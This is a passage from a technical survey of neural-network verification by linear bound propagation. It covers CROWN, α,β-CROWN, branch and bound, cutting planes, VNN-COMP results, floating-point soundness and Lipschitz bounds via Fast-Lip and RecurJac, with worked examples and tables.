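Substituting the parabolas into the last layer produces a quadratic function zᵀQz + 2pz + s of the earlier activations z, where s is now a constant. The matrix Q is WᵀDW, and the diagonal entries of D are the quadratic coefficients multiplied by the output weights. If these entries have different signs, finding the maximum or minimum is in general a non-convex problem. Zhang and colleagues make the problem convex by using parabolas only for lower bounds on the activations and straight lines for upper bounds. They solve it by projected gradient descent, since it no longer has the simple closed form of the linear case.

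With a single hidden layer, z is the network's input and the method works directly. In deeper networks, it stops the substitution at z and uses only the numerical range of each entry of z, which discards the relationships between entries. The 2018 results for the quadratic variant cover only two-layer networks. Quadratic bounds still rely on more computationally demanding tools. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, generates candidate inequalities by solving convex quadratic programmes and then checks them with sum-of-squares certificates.

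### What the computation costs

Computing linear bounds requires no solver, because the backward pass is almost entirely matrix products. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the pass gives the same bound as a linear programme that uses the same two bounding lines for each neuron.

Consider a network with m layers of n neurons each. A backward pass for one neuron multiplies a row of n coefficients by an n × n matrix at each layer, which takes n² multiplications per layer and at most mn² in total, about as many as a gradient computation. Every neuron in the earlier layers needs such a pass too. With mn neurons in the network, the total is at most

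mn · mn² = m²n³,

up to a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues reach the same O(m²n³) by counting layers. Bounding all n neurons of layer k together takes about k products of n × n matrices, or kn³ multiplications, and the sum 1 + 2 + … + m is about m²/2.

Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the time by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. The formula predicts that going from five layers of 2,048 neurons to six multiplies the time by 1.44. For ℓ∞ balls, Zhang and colleagues measured an increase from 36.7 to 49.3 seconds per image, a factor of 1.34.

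Breaking an activation function into simpler functions also makes a network effectively deeper. α-CROWN does this with Mish, for which it has no built-in linear bounds. In tests by Kern and colleagues on 100 colour photographs, computing α-CROWN's initial bounds took 451 seconds for Mish and between 13 and 16 seconds for each of the four other activations it could handle.

Wide layers can require too much memory. To bound a whole layer at once, a program stores a coefficient matrix with one row for each neuron in that layer and one column for each neuron in the layer the pass has reached. For two layers of 100,000 neurons, the matrix has ten billion coefficients and takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Computing the rows in batches saves memory but not time.

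Current implementations skip some of the intermediate backward passes. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe Luna, a C++ program that runs interval propagation first and then runs intermediate backward passes only for layers that contain unstable neurons. Tanh and sigmoid networks have no stable neurons, so Luna can't skip any passes for them this way. In a faster mode, called CROWN-IBP, it uses the interval ranges for all intermediate layers and runs only the final backward pass, which gives looser bounds. LeCates and Wu add that Luna, like other leading verifiers, computes in floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding errors.

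Matrix products also run well on graphics processors, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) later used to compute many bounds in parallel.

### The 2018 results

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on fully connected classifiers for two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The ReLU networks and the 100 test images came from Weng and colleagues. Each image had a randomly chosen wrong class as its target. The averages exclude images that the network misclassified. All computations ran on a single CPU thread.

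The experiments measured the certified radius, the largest ε for which the method could prove that no change of size ε makes the target class win. This number has no direct formula, because changing ε changes every neuron's range and therefore every line. Both groups found it by binary search, recomputing all the bounds at each step.

The table compares Fast-Lin with CROWN under the area rule. The first number in each network name is the number of layers, and the second is the number of neurons per layer.

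| Network | Norm | Radius, Fast-Lin | Radius, CROWN | Gain | Seconds, Fast-Lin | Seconds, CROWN | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4×1024 | ℓ₁ | 1.576 | 1.882 | 19% | 1.80 | 3.54 | 2.0 |
| MNIST 4×1024 | ℓ₂ | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 1.78 | 3.79 | 2.1 |
| MNIST 4×1024 | ℓ∞ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.53 | 3.57 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 7×1024 | ℓ₁ | 0.865 | 1.091 | 26% | 13.21 | 22.43 | 1.7 |
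| CIFAR-10 7×1024 | ℓ₂ | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 12.57 | 21.82 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 7×1024 | ℓ∞ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 8.98 | 16.66 | 1.9 |

Zhang and colleagues say that CROWN takes less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, but the ratio is slightly above two in two of the MNIST rows. A factor of about two is plausible because Fast-Lin can use one coefficient matrix for both bounds, while CROWN needs two. The gain in radius tends to grow with depth. It was 8 to 10% for two-layer MNIST networks and reached 28% for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

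The 2018 CROWN paper estimates that smooth activations take about 20% longer than ReLU. This fits its results for the six-layer CIFAR-10 networks, where tanh and arctan took 16 to 25% longer, but on the MNIST networks they took 28 to 40% longer. The main text says the MNIST networks have three layers, while the appendix lists the same results under four.

The certified radii for tanh were about half those for ReLU on the CIFAR-10 networks, for example 0.00055 instead of 0.00114 in the ℓ∞ norm. The paper gives no exact radii or attack results for the tanh networks, so we can't tell whether they were less robust or their bounds were looser.

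### How close the radii were to the truth

Exact answers were available only for tiny networks. Weng and colleagues ran Reluplex on MNIST classifiers with 20 neurons per hidden layer. They also solved the linear programme with the full triangle around each ReLU, at every layer. These are their average ℓ∞ radii and times per image, again for random target classes:

| Method | Radius, 2×20 | Time, 2×20 | Radius, 3×20 | Time, 3×20 |
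|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | 0.0309 | 3.25 ms | 0.0229 | 6.12 ms |
| Linear programmes | 0.0319 | 1.93 s | 0.0246 | 7.16 s |
| Reluplex (exact) | 0.0777 | 38 s | 0.0682 | 11.6 hours |

The exact radius was 2.5 to 3 times larger than Fast-Lin's, but the linear programmes improved on Fast-Lin by only 3 to 7%. Better bounding lines could therefore close little of the gap, which matches what Salman and colleagues later found for a range of image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN and, for two-layer networks, its quadratic variant gave the largest radii of the fast methods on small networks like these.

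For networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues found it practical to solve a linear programme only for the output, so they took the ranges of the hidden neurons from Fast-Lin. We can also compare CROWN with this method, because both groups used the same networks and images. With two layers, CROWN's ℓ∞ radius was 0.0335 and the linear programme's was 0.0339. With three layers, CROWN's was larger, at 0.0258 against 0.0243. CROWN's tighter ranges for the hidden neurons evidently outweighed the looser relaxation in its final step. The linear programmes took 21 and 53 seconds per image, while CROWN took 0.17 and 1.4 seconds on a different processor.

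In absolute terms, the certified radii were small. If a pixel's full range is 1, the radius of 0.00997 for the four-layer MNIST network is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and the radius of 0.00169 for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network is less than half a step. The smallest harmful changes that an attack found were about 13 times larger than the certified radius for both networks, and about 4 times larger for the two-layer MNIST network. The true radius lies between the certified radius and the size of the change the attack found, so these ratios overstate the looseness of the bounds by an unknown amount.

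No fast method is known that can keep this gap small for every network. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ₁ radius, where n is the number of neurons. For the 3,072 hidden neurons of the four-layer MNIST network, ln n is about 8. This is a worst-case result, and training strongly affects what a method can certify. When Weng and colleagues trained the same kind of four-layer network on adversarial examples, Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.008 to 0.112, while test accuracy fell from 98.6% to 98.1%.

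## From CROWN to α,β-CROWN: general graphs, optimised slopes and splitting

The 2018 version of CROWN handled only layered networks, chose each ReLU's lower slope by a fixed rule and could not continue when a bound was inconclusive. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers removed these limits one at a time, and the verifier α,β-CROWN combines the results. The verifier takes a function F and a box of inputs and tries to prove that F(x) > 0 everywhere in the box. According to Li and colleagues, it usually searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent first, then computes one set of linear bounds, and splits the problem only if neither step settles the question.

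### Any computation graph

The software library auto_LiRPA extended the backward pass from chains of layers to any computation graph. A computation graph breaks a function into elementary operations, such as additions, matrix products and ReLUs, with arrows from each operation to the ones that use its result. In the residual network x + 0.1 · NN(x), for example, one arrow takes x directly to the final addition and another takes it into the network NN. The Lyapunov expression V(g(x)) − V(x) is also a single graph, even if V and g are both networks.

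Each operation needs linear lower and upper bounds in terms of its own inputs. Additions and products with fixed weights are already linear. For a product of two variables, the McCormick relaxation supplies bounds such as

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y,

which follows from (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, where l_x and l_y are the smallest values of x and y. The library has similar rules for division, sine, exponentials and many other operations, and it can also add a function's gradient to the graph and bound that.

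Several later operations may use the result of one operation, and each passes a coefficient back to it. The program adds up these coefficients and applies the operation's linear bounds only when the last one has arrived. If it applied the bounds to each coefficient separately, it would lose cancellations like that of ReLU(r) in Singh and colleagues' example.

### Tuning the slopes

α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* introduced in 2020, treats the lower slope of every unstable ReLU as an adjustable number α between 0 and 1. It looks for the slopes that give the best final bound:

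maximise over α the minimum over x of L(x, α),

where L is the linear lower bound from the backward pass. The inner minimum has the usual closed form. For the outer maximum, α-CROWN uses gradient ascent and moves any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end. Every slope in the range is sound, so the program can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

The two-neuron network, with N(x) = ReLU(s) + ReLU(d), s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, shows the effect. With slope a for the first ReLU and a′ for the second,

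N(x) ≥ a·s + a′·d = (a + a′)x₁ + (a − a′)x₂.

The minimum over the box is −2 · max(a, a′). CROWN's rule starts with both slopes at 1, where the bound is −2. The derivative of the bound with respect to a slope is that neuron's pre-activation at the minimising input. At the start, the linear function is 2x₁, which is smallest along the whole edge x₁ = −1. At the midpoint of that edge, s and d are both −1, so gradient ascent lowers both slopes. With a step size of 0.5, the slopes go from 1 to 0.5 to 0, and the bound rises from −2 to −1 to the exact value, 0.

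Under the fixed rule, a tighter pre-activation range can worsen the final lower bound, as it did when the sum fed a second-layer neuron and the rule chose slope 1. With adjustable slopes, a tighter range can't worsen the best achievable bound, because the same lower slopes remain available and the upper line only gets closer to the ReLU.

A ReLU can have many slopes at once, because LeCates and Wu use separate sets of slopes for the output's lower and upper bounds, and further sets for the passes that compute the ranges of intermediate neurons. They tune all the slopes only to improve the final bound. The optimiser may therefore loosen an intermediate range if that helps in the short run, so their program always uses the tightest range found so far. In deeper networks the optimisation problem is non-convex, and gradient ascent may not find the best slopes.

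### The convex relaxation barrier

Tuning the slopes can't lower the example's upper bound of 3. This is an instance of what Salman and colleagues call the "convex relaxation barrier", which limits every method that relaxes neurons one at a time over fixed ranges.

Splitting the problem overcomes the barrier because the relaxation is tighter on a smaller range. Another way is to add constraints that link several neurons, and leading verifiers use both methods.

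### Splitting the input box

Branch and bound on the input works as follows:

1. Put the whole box on a list of unverified boxes.
2. Take a batch of boxes off the list and compute a bound for each.
3. Discard every box whose bound proves the property. Cut each of the others in half along one dimension and put both halves on the list.
4. Stop when the list is empty, when a counterexample turns up or when time runs out.

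A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at the same time.

In the example, splitting the box at x₁ = 0 lowers the upper bound for the whole box from 3 to 8/3. On the right half, where x₁ lies in [0, 1], both pre-activations lie in [−1, 2]. The upper line for each ReLU is 2/3 · (y + 1), and their sum is 4/3 · (x₁ + 1), which is at most 8/3. On the left half, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 1], and the same calculation gives at most 4/3.

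Cutting x₂ at 0 also gives 8/3, but on both halves, so neither is close to finished. The choice of dimension therefore matters, and Li and colleagues describe two common rules. The naive rule cuts the longest side. The "smart" rule uses the coefficients aᵢ of the linear bound and cuts the dimension with the largest value of

|aᵢ| · (uᵢ − ℓᵢ),

which is the amount by which the bound changes from one end of that side to the other. For the original box, the upper bound is x₁ + 2, so x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores 0.

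Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 2.45. The smart rule cuts x₁ at 0 and then cuts the right half at x₁ = 1/2. The two new pieces have bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so the proof takes five bound computations. The naive rule, if it also starts with x₁, next cuts the right half along x₂, which is now the longer side. Both pieces have a bound of 2.5 and each need another cut, for a total of nine computations. Li and colleagues often prefer the smart rule but note that it does not always help.

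If the true minimum of F is positive, bounding F on small enough boxes will prove it, but the number of boxes can be enormous. Halving every side once produces 2ⁿ boxes in n dimensions. That is 64 boxes for a system with six state variables, but for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image the number has 925 digits. Input splitting therefore suits control problems with a few state variables, or functions that vary mainly along a few dimensions.

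### Splitting neurons

When the input has many dimensions, verifiers usually split neurons. One branch assumes that an unstable ReLU's pre-activation is non-negative and the other that it is non-positive, so the ReLU is linear in both. Splitting both neurons of the example gives four branches, in which the output is s + d = 2x₁, s, d or 0. None of these exceeds 2 on the box, so the upper bound is now exact. With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ branches, but a proof may need only a fraction of them.

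A plain backward pass doesn't use the assumption that defines the branch. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, note that a naive neuron split may therefore fail to tighten the bounds. It can also make them worse. For example, in the branch s ≥ 0, with the other neuron's slope kept at 0, the lower bound becomes N(x) ≥ s. Its minimum over the box is −2, whereas the bound before the split was 0. The minimum occurs at x = (−1, −1), which is outside the branch because s is negative there.

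β-CROWN (2021) solves this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. Within the branch, βs is never negative, so subtracting it from a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound:

N(x) ≥ s − βs = (1 − β)s.

The minimum over the box is −2|1 − β|, and β = 1 brings the bound back to 0. This standard technique, called Lagrangian relaxation, replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it, weighted by a multiplier β. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers by gradient ascent together with the slopes.

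ReLU has an obvious splitting point, since it is linear on each side of zero. GenBaB extends neuron splitting to other nonlinear operations, such as tanh, sine and products. Splitting narrows their input ranges, which allows tighter lines even though the operations stay nonlinear. For the tanh neuron between −1 and 2, the upper line was up to 0.72 above the curve. If we split the range at 0 and use the tangent at y = 1 on the right half, the upper lines are at most 0.34 above the curve.

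### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for the network but rules out some of the values that the relaxation allows. In the example, a suitable one is

ReLU(s) + ReLU(d) ≤ x₁ + 1.

The left side is convex in x and the right side is linear, so the inequality holds throughout the box if it holds at the four corners. Both sides equal 2 at the two corners with x₁ = 1 and 0 at the two with x₁ = −1. The inequality gives the exact upper bound of 2 without splitting because it constrains the sum of the two neurons, which relaxing them one at a time cannot do.

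Finding useful inequalities is harder in a network with thousands of neurons. α,β-CROWN uses GCP-CROWN to include general cutting planes in bound propagation, each with its own multiplier, and BICCOS to derive new cutting planes from branches it has already verified.

### Clipping away what is already proved

Splitting should also tighten the ranges of neurons in the middle layers, but recomputing these ranges in every branch is slow. Existing verifiers therefore kept the ranges from before the first split and optimised only the final layer's bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates these ranges with less computation, using linear inequalities that bound propagation already produces.

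The output bound is one source of inequalities. In the example, the first pass showed that N(x) ≤ x₁ + 2. If the goal is to prove that the output is below 2.45, every input with x₁ < 0.45 is safe, so the verifier can shrink the box to 0.45 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. On this smaller box, both pre-activations lie in [−0.55, 2], and the upper bound is about 2.43. This completes the proof with two bound computations and no splits, compared with five bound computations under the smart splitting rule.

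This version, relaxed clipping, has a closed form. Suppose the inputs still to be checked satisfy a·x + c ≤ 0. For a coordinate with aᵢ > 0, the largest possible value of xᵢ occurs when all the other terms are as small as the box allows, so

xᵢ ≤ −(c + the smallest value of Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼxⱼ) / aᵢ.

If aᵢ is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for all neurons on the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full recomputation could take 10 seconds.

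Complete clipping keeps the inequality instead of using it to shrink the input box. To bound a neuron subject to one inequality, it introduces a multiplier β, as β-CROWN does. The resulting bound is concave and piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where an input coefficient changes sign. Sorting these breakpoints gives the exact optimum in about n log n steps for n inputs. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues compared it with the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations. A round took 0.0028 seconds with complete clipping and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, and the mean error was below 0.001 for both.

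In the most favourable cases, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. For neural Lyapunov functions, α,β-CROWN's developers report that clipping can cut the total running time by more than half.

### Competition results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. The scores on each benchmark are then scaled so that the best tool gets 100. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives these results for the 16 benchmarks of the regular track:

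| Tool | Score | "Holds" | "Violated" | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

The last column includes claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. SobolBox is a special case because it uses samples and local searches to infer that a property holds, without proving it. NeuralSAT, in second place, also computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA. The organisers concluded that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

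α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. There were 13 tools, and the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Second place went to a newcomer, vibecheck, which a two-person team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It too combines bound propagation, slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN and branch and bound. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

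The ninth-placed tool, SuperSimple, shows what the basic method can achieve. It searches for counterexamples, runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if the result is still undecided. It finished ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, partly because it entered every benchmark and nnenum entered only 12.

The placings are not a neutral measure of the methods, because teams can tune their tools to the benchmarks and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular ones, although at least half of the participants had to vote for each. One of the 2026 benchmarks draws on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties with 1,000 seconds for each, and it timed out on 14% of the properties for one of the networks.

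### Luna: the same method in C++

auto_LiRPA is written in Python, which makes it awkward to build into verifiers in other languages. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna as a C++ alternative and compared the two on 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from 2025. Both tools ran 20 rounds of slope optimisation with the same learning rate.

On CPUs, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances within 300 seconds and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five benchmarks, equal on four and slightly looser on two. The largest difference was on a benchmark of aircraft-taxiing controllers, where the average width of the output interval was 43.4 for Luna and 48.5 for auto_LiRPA. On GPUs, both tools finished every instance, and Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, depending on the benchmark.

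Some of this advantage comes from start-up time. On ordinary processors, auto_LiRPA's average never fell below five seconds, even for a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters that Luna handled in half a second. For the larger CIFAR-100 networks on graphics processors, where start-up matters less, the averages were 13.3 and 25.4 seconds. The comparison covers only computing bounds, because Luna has no branch and bound. Luna also can't yet optimise slopes for the sigmoid.

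### Rounding errors

The soundness theorems are about real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. Consider a network that computes

ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 for x in [0, 1].

Over the real numbers, the network outputs x. Interval propagation in 32-bit arithmetic gives the range [0, 0] and would certify that the output never exceeds 0.5. This is true for a 32-bit implementation, which returns 0 for every x, but false for the real-valued network and a 64-bit implementation. CROWN adds the two constants during its backward pass and gets the correct range here, but its long sums of products also accumulate rounding errors.

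The competition ran into this problem in 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools a second time and accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth. The number of incorrect answers rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT, while α,β-CROWN and nnenum still had none. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. The additional cases are therefore not necessarily errors by the verifiers.

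The 2026 rules therefore require every counterexample to satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported the property as proved. One fixed program computes the output, but it also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

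A more basic remedy is directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example above, the upper end of the sum becomes 16,777,218 and the output range becomes [0, 2], which is loose but sound. DeepPoly was designed with such rounding in mind, and PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. The fast matrix libraries behind most other leading tools round to the nearest number. A verifier could still use those libraries to find its slopes and multipliers, because any permitted values give sound bounds. It would then need directed rounding only to recompute the final ranges and bounds.

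Alternatively, the verifier can write a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, using exact fractions if necessary. This would catch programming errors as well as rounding errors. The main obstacle is proof size. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes algorithms that remove facts the verifier learned but did not need. The best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82% smaller and checking 30 to 88% faster, but added 7 to 20% to the verification time. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 named compulsory proofs as a long-term goal.

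## Bounding gradients with intervals: Lipschitz constants and RecurJac

α,β-CROWN's slopes, splits and cutting planes all serve to bound a network's output. A proof about a continuous-time system also needs bounds on the gradient. The simplest way to get them is to find a range for the derivative of each activation function and multiply these ranges through the layers.

### The gradient as a product

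By the chain rule, each linear layer contributes its weight matrix to the gradient, and each activation layer contributes the derivatives of its neurons. For a network with m layers and one output,

∇N(x) = Wₘ Dₘ₋₁ Wₘ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where Dₖ is a diagonal matrix with the derivatives σ′(yₖ) on its diagonal. The weights are fixed, so the gradient varies with x only through these derivatives.

CROWN already provides a range [l, u] for every pre-activation, which gives a range for the derivative of every activation function. A ReLU has derivative 1 if l > 0 and 0 if u < 0. If the range contains 0, the derivative can be anything in [0, 1], including the subgradients at 0. For a smooth activation, σ′ takes its largest and smallest values either at an endpoint of the range or at a point inside it where σ″ = 0.

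The derivative of tanh is sech²(y) = 1 − tanh²(y), which has a single peak at y = 0. For the tanh neuron with input between −1 and 2, the derivative ranges from 0.071 at y = 2 to 1 at y = 0, so checking only the end-points would miss the maximum. The derivative of GELU has critical points at −√2 and √2. On [0, 2], it is 0.5 at 0 and 1.085 at 2, but reaches its maximum of 1.129 at √2. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, use exact ranges like these in their verifier LightCROWN.

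### The interval backward pass

Let Gₖ be the row vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations zₖ. It starts as Gₘ₋₁ = Wₘ, and each step toward the input computes

Gₖ₋₁ = Gₖ Dₖ Wₖ,

until G₀ is the gradient. The interval version stores a lowest value L and a highest value U for each entry of Gₖ, and each step has two parts.

The first part multiplies the entry by its neuron's derivative, which lies in some range [p, q] with p ≥ 0. The result depends on signs:

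- The new lower value is pL if L ≥ 0 and qL if L < 0.
- The new upper value is qU if U ≥ 0 and pU if U < 0.

The second part multiplies by the weight matrix. With L̃ and Ũ for the vectors of new values, and W⁺ and W⁻ for the positive and negative entries of Wₖ,

Lₖ₋₁ = L̃W⁺ + ŨW⁻,  Uₖ₋₁ = ŨW⁺ + L̃W⁻.

A negative weight swaps the two ends of the interval, as it does when intervals are used to bound the output. For activations like GELU, whose derivative can be negative, the first part must take the smallest and largest of the four products pL, pU, qL and qU.

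### A tanh example

The function

h(x) = tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x/2)

is a network with one input and two tanh neurons. The entries of W₁ are 1 and 1/2, and W₂ is (1, −2). Its derivative is

h′(x) = sech²(x) − sech²(x/2).

For x in [0, 1], the pre-activations lie in [0, 1] and [0, 1/2], so the derivatives of the neurons lie in [0.420, 1] and [0.786, 1]. Multiplying by the output weights gives [0.420, 1] and [−2, −1.573]. After multiplying by the input weights and adding, we get

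−0.580 ≤ h′(x) ≤ 0.214.

The true range is [−0.366, 0]. The function never increases on this interval, but the interval bound cannot prove it.

Both derivative ranges are exact, so the whole error comes from adding them as if they were unrelated. The upper end, 0.214, would require x = 0 in the first term and x = 1 in the second, and the lower end would require the opposite. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range of x − x for the same reason.

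Splitting the interval at 0.5 tightens the bounds on h′ to [−0.520, 0.060], since they are [−0.214, 0.060] on [0, 0.5] and [−0.520, 0] on [0.5, 1]. However, on any piece [0, w] with w > 0, the upper bound is 1 − sech²(w/2), which is positive, so splitting alone never proves that h′ ≤ 0 all the way to x = 0.

### What a local Lipschitz constant certifies

Most early work on gradient bounds was about the robustness of classifiers. A local Lipschitz constant of a function g on a region is a number L such that

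|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the region.

Any number larger than a valid Lipschitz constant L is also valid, but smaller constants are more useful. For a smooth function on a ball or a box, the smallest valid L is the largest dual norm of the gradient over that region. If we measure changes to the input in the ℓ∞ norm, this is the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

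Suppose g is the margin between the correct class and a rival, and L holds on a ball of radius R around the input x₀. The margin can fall by at most L times the distance moved, so it stays positive for every change smaller than

min(R, g(x₀)/L).

The two-neuron network N(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how intervals affect this radius. At x₀ = (0.5, 0) the output is 1, and the radius should bound how far x can move before the output reaches 0. Where the gradient exists, it is (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (0, 0), depending on which ReLUs are active. The absolute values of its entries sum to at most 2, so L = 2 and the certified radius is 1/2. This radius is exact because the output is 0 at the origin, which is 1/2 away from x₀.

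The interval pass gives [0, 2] for the first entry of the gradient and [−1, 1] for the second. Both ranges are exact, but no single input has a gradient with 2 in the first entry and 1 or −1 in the second. Adding the largest absolute values of the two ranges still gives 3, which shrinks the certified radius to 1/3.

### Kinks and the Clarke Jacobian

A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, so the formula for the smallest L needs a substitute there, the Clarke Jacobian. At a point x, this is the set of all limits of ordinary Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points that approach x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For a single ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is [0, 1]. Where a function is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

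In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved that the smallest local Lipschitz constant on an open region equals the largest norm of any matrix in these sets. The result holds for every Lipschitz continuous function, including those with several outputs.

They also warn that the chain rule can give a wrong answer at a kink. The expression 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0 because it sets the derivative of the ReLU at 0 to 0. Jordan and Dimakis proved that such failures do not occur for almost all choices of weights, if we allow every value in [0, 1] at each kink.

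The interval pass gives valid bounds even in the exceptional cases. For this expression it gives 2 − [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], which is loose but contains the correct value.

### From Fast-Lip to RecurJac

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published alongside Fast-Lin in 2018, is the interval pass for ReLU networks. With one hidden layer, neurons that are always active contribute a fixed amount to each entry of the gradient. Fast-Lip adds the positive contributions of unstable neurons to this amount to get the upper bound, and the negative contributions to get the lower bound. In deeper networks, it repeats this layer by layer.

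Fast-Lip's results depended strongly on depth and on the norm. For the two-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, its average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0251, compared with 0.0308 for Fast-Lin. With three layers, the radii were 0.0124 and 0.0222 respectively. In the ℓ₁ norm, Fast-Lip did better on the two-layer network, with a radius of 5.10 compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for the linear programmes. A likely reason is that the dual of the ℓ₁ norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, so bounding each entry separately does not loosen the bound in the final step. The ℓ∞ bound, however, adds up maxima that may occur at different inputs.

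An older method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices to get one Lipschitz constant for all inputs. It certified an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.00007 on the three-layer network.

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) extended the approach to leaky ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and other activations whose derivatives are bounded and never negative. It also reduced the error that builds up with depth by no longer using numerical bounds for an entry of Gₖ once its sign is known.

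If an entry is known to be non-negative, the sign of the next weight determines which end of the neuron's derivative range gives the worst case, and RecurJac fixes the derivative at that end. The entry can then stay as an expression in the weights and derivatives of later layers, and RecurJac merges the two neighbouring weight matrices into one. This leaves the same kind of problem with one fewer layer, so RecurJac can repeat the procedure.

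A three-layer network shows the benefit. Let its output be ReLU(t), with

t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 5,

for x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Both inner ReLUs are always active, so t = 2x₁ − 5 and the output does not depend on x₂. Only the outer ReLU is unstable, since t lies in [−1, 1]. The interval pass gives [0, 1] for the derivative with respect to each inner ReLU, and then [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] for x₂. RecurJac keeps both entries as expressions, because neither can be negative. Merging the weights gives x₂ the coefficient 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0, so its derivative is exactly 0.

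For networks with up to ten layers, RecurJac's local Lipschitz constants were sometimes a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's. The gains in certified radius were more modest. These are average ℓ∞ radii on digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, for random target classes:

| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.0237 | 0.0287 |
| 3 layers | adversarial | 0.1175 | 0.1375 |
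| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.0188 | 0.0240 |
| 4 layers | adversarial | 0.0527 | 0.0860 |

RecurJac can also start from the input, which usually gives slightly tighter bounds, but it must then run once for each input coordinate instead of once for each output. On a ten-layer classifier of colour photographs, the backward version took 10.5 seconds to compute one Lipschitz constant, while the two forward versions took one hour and five hours.

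The experiments on radii also used a refinement that applies to any local Lipschitz constant. Near x₀ the region is small and the constant is usually smaller too. Instead of multiplying the constant for the whole ball by R, we can integrate the constants of the growing balls:

|g(x) − g(x₀)| ≤ ∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt.

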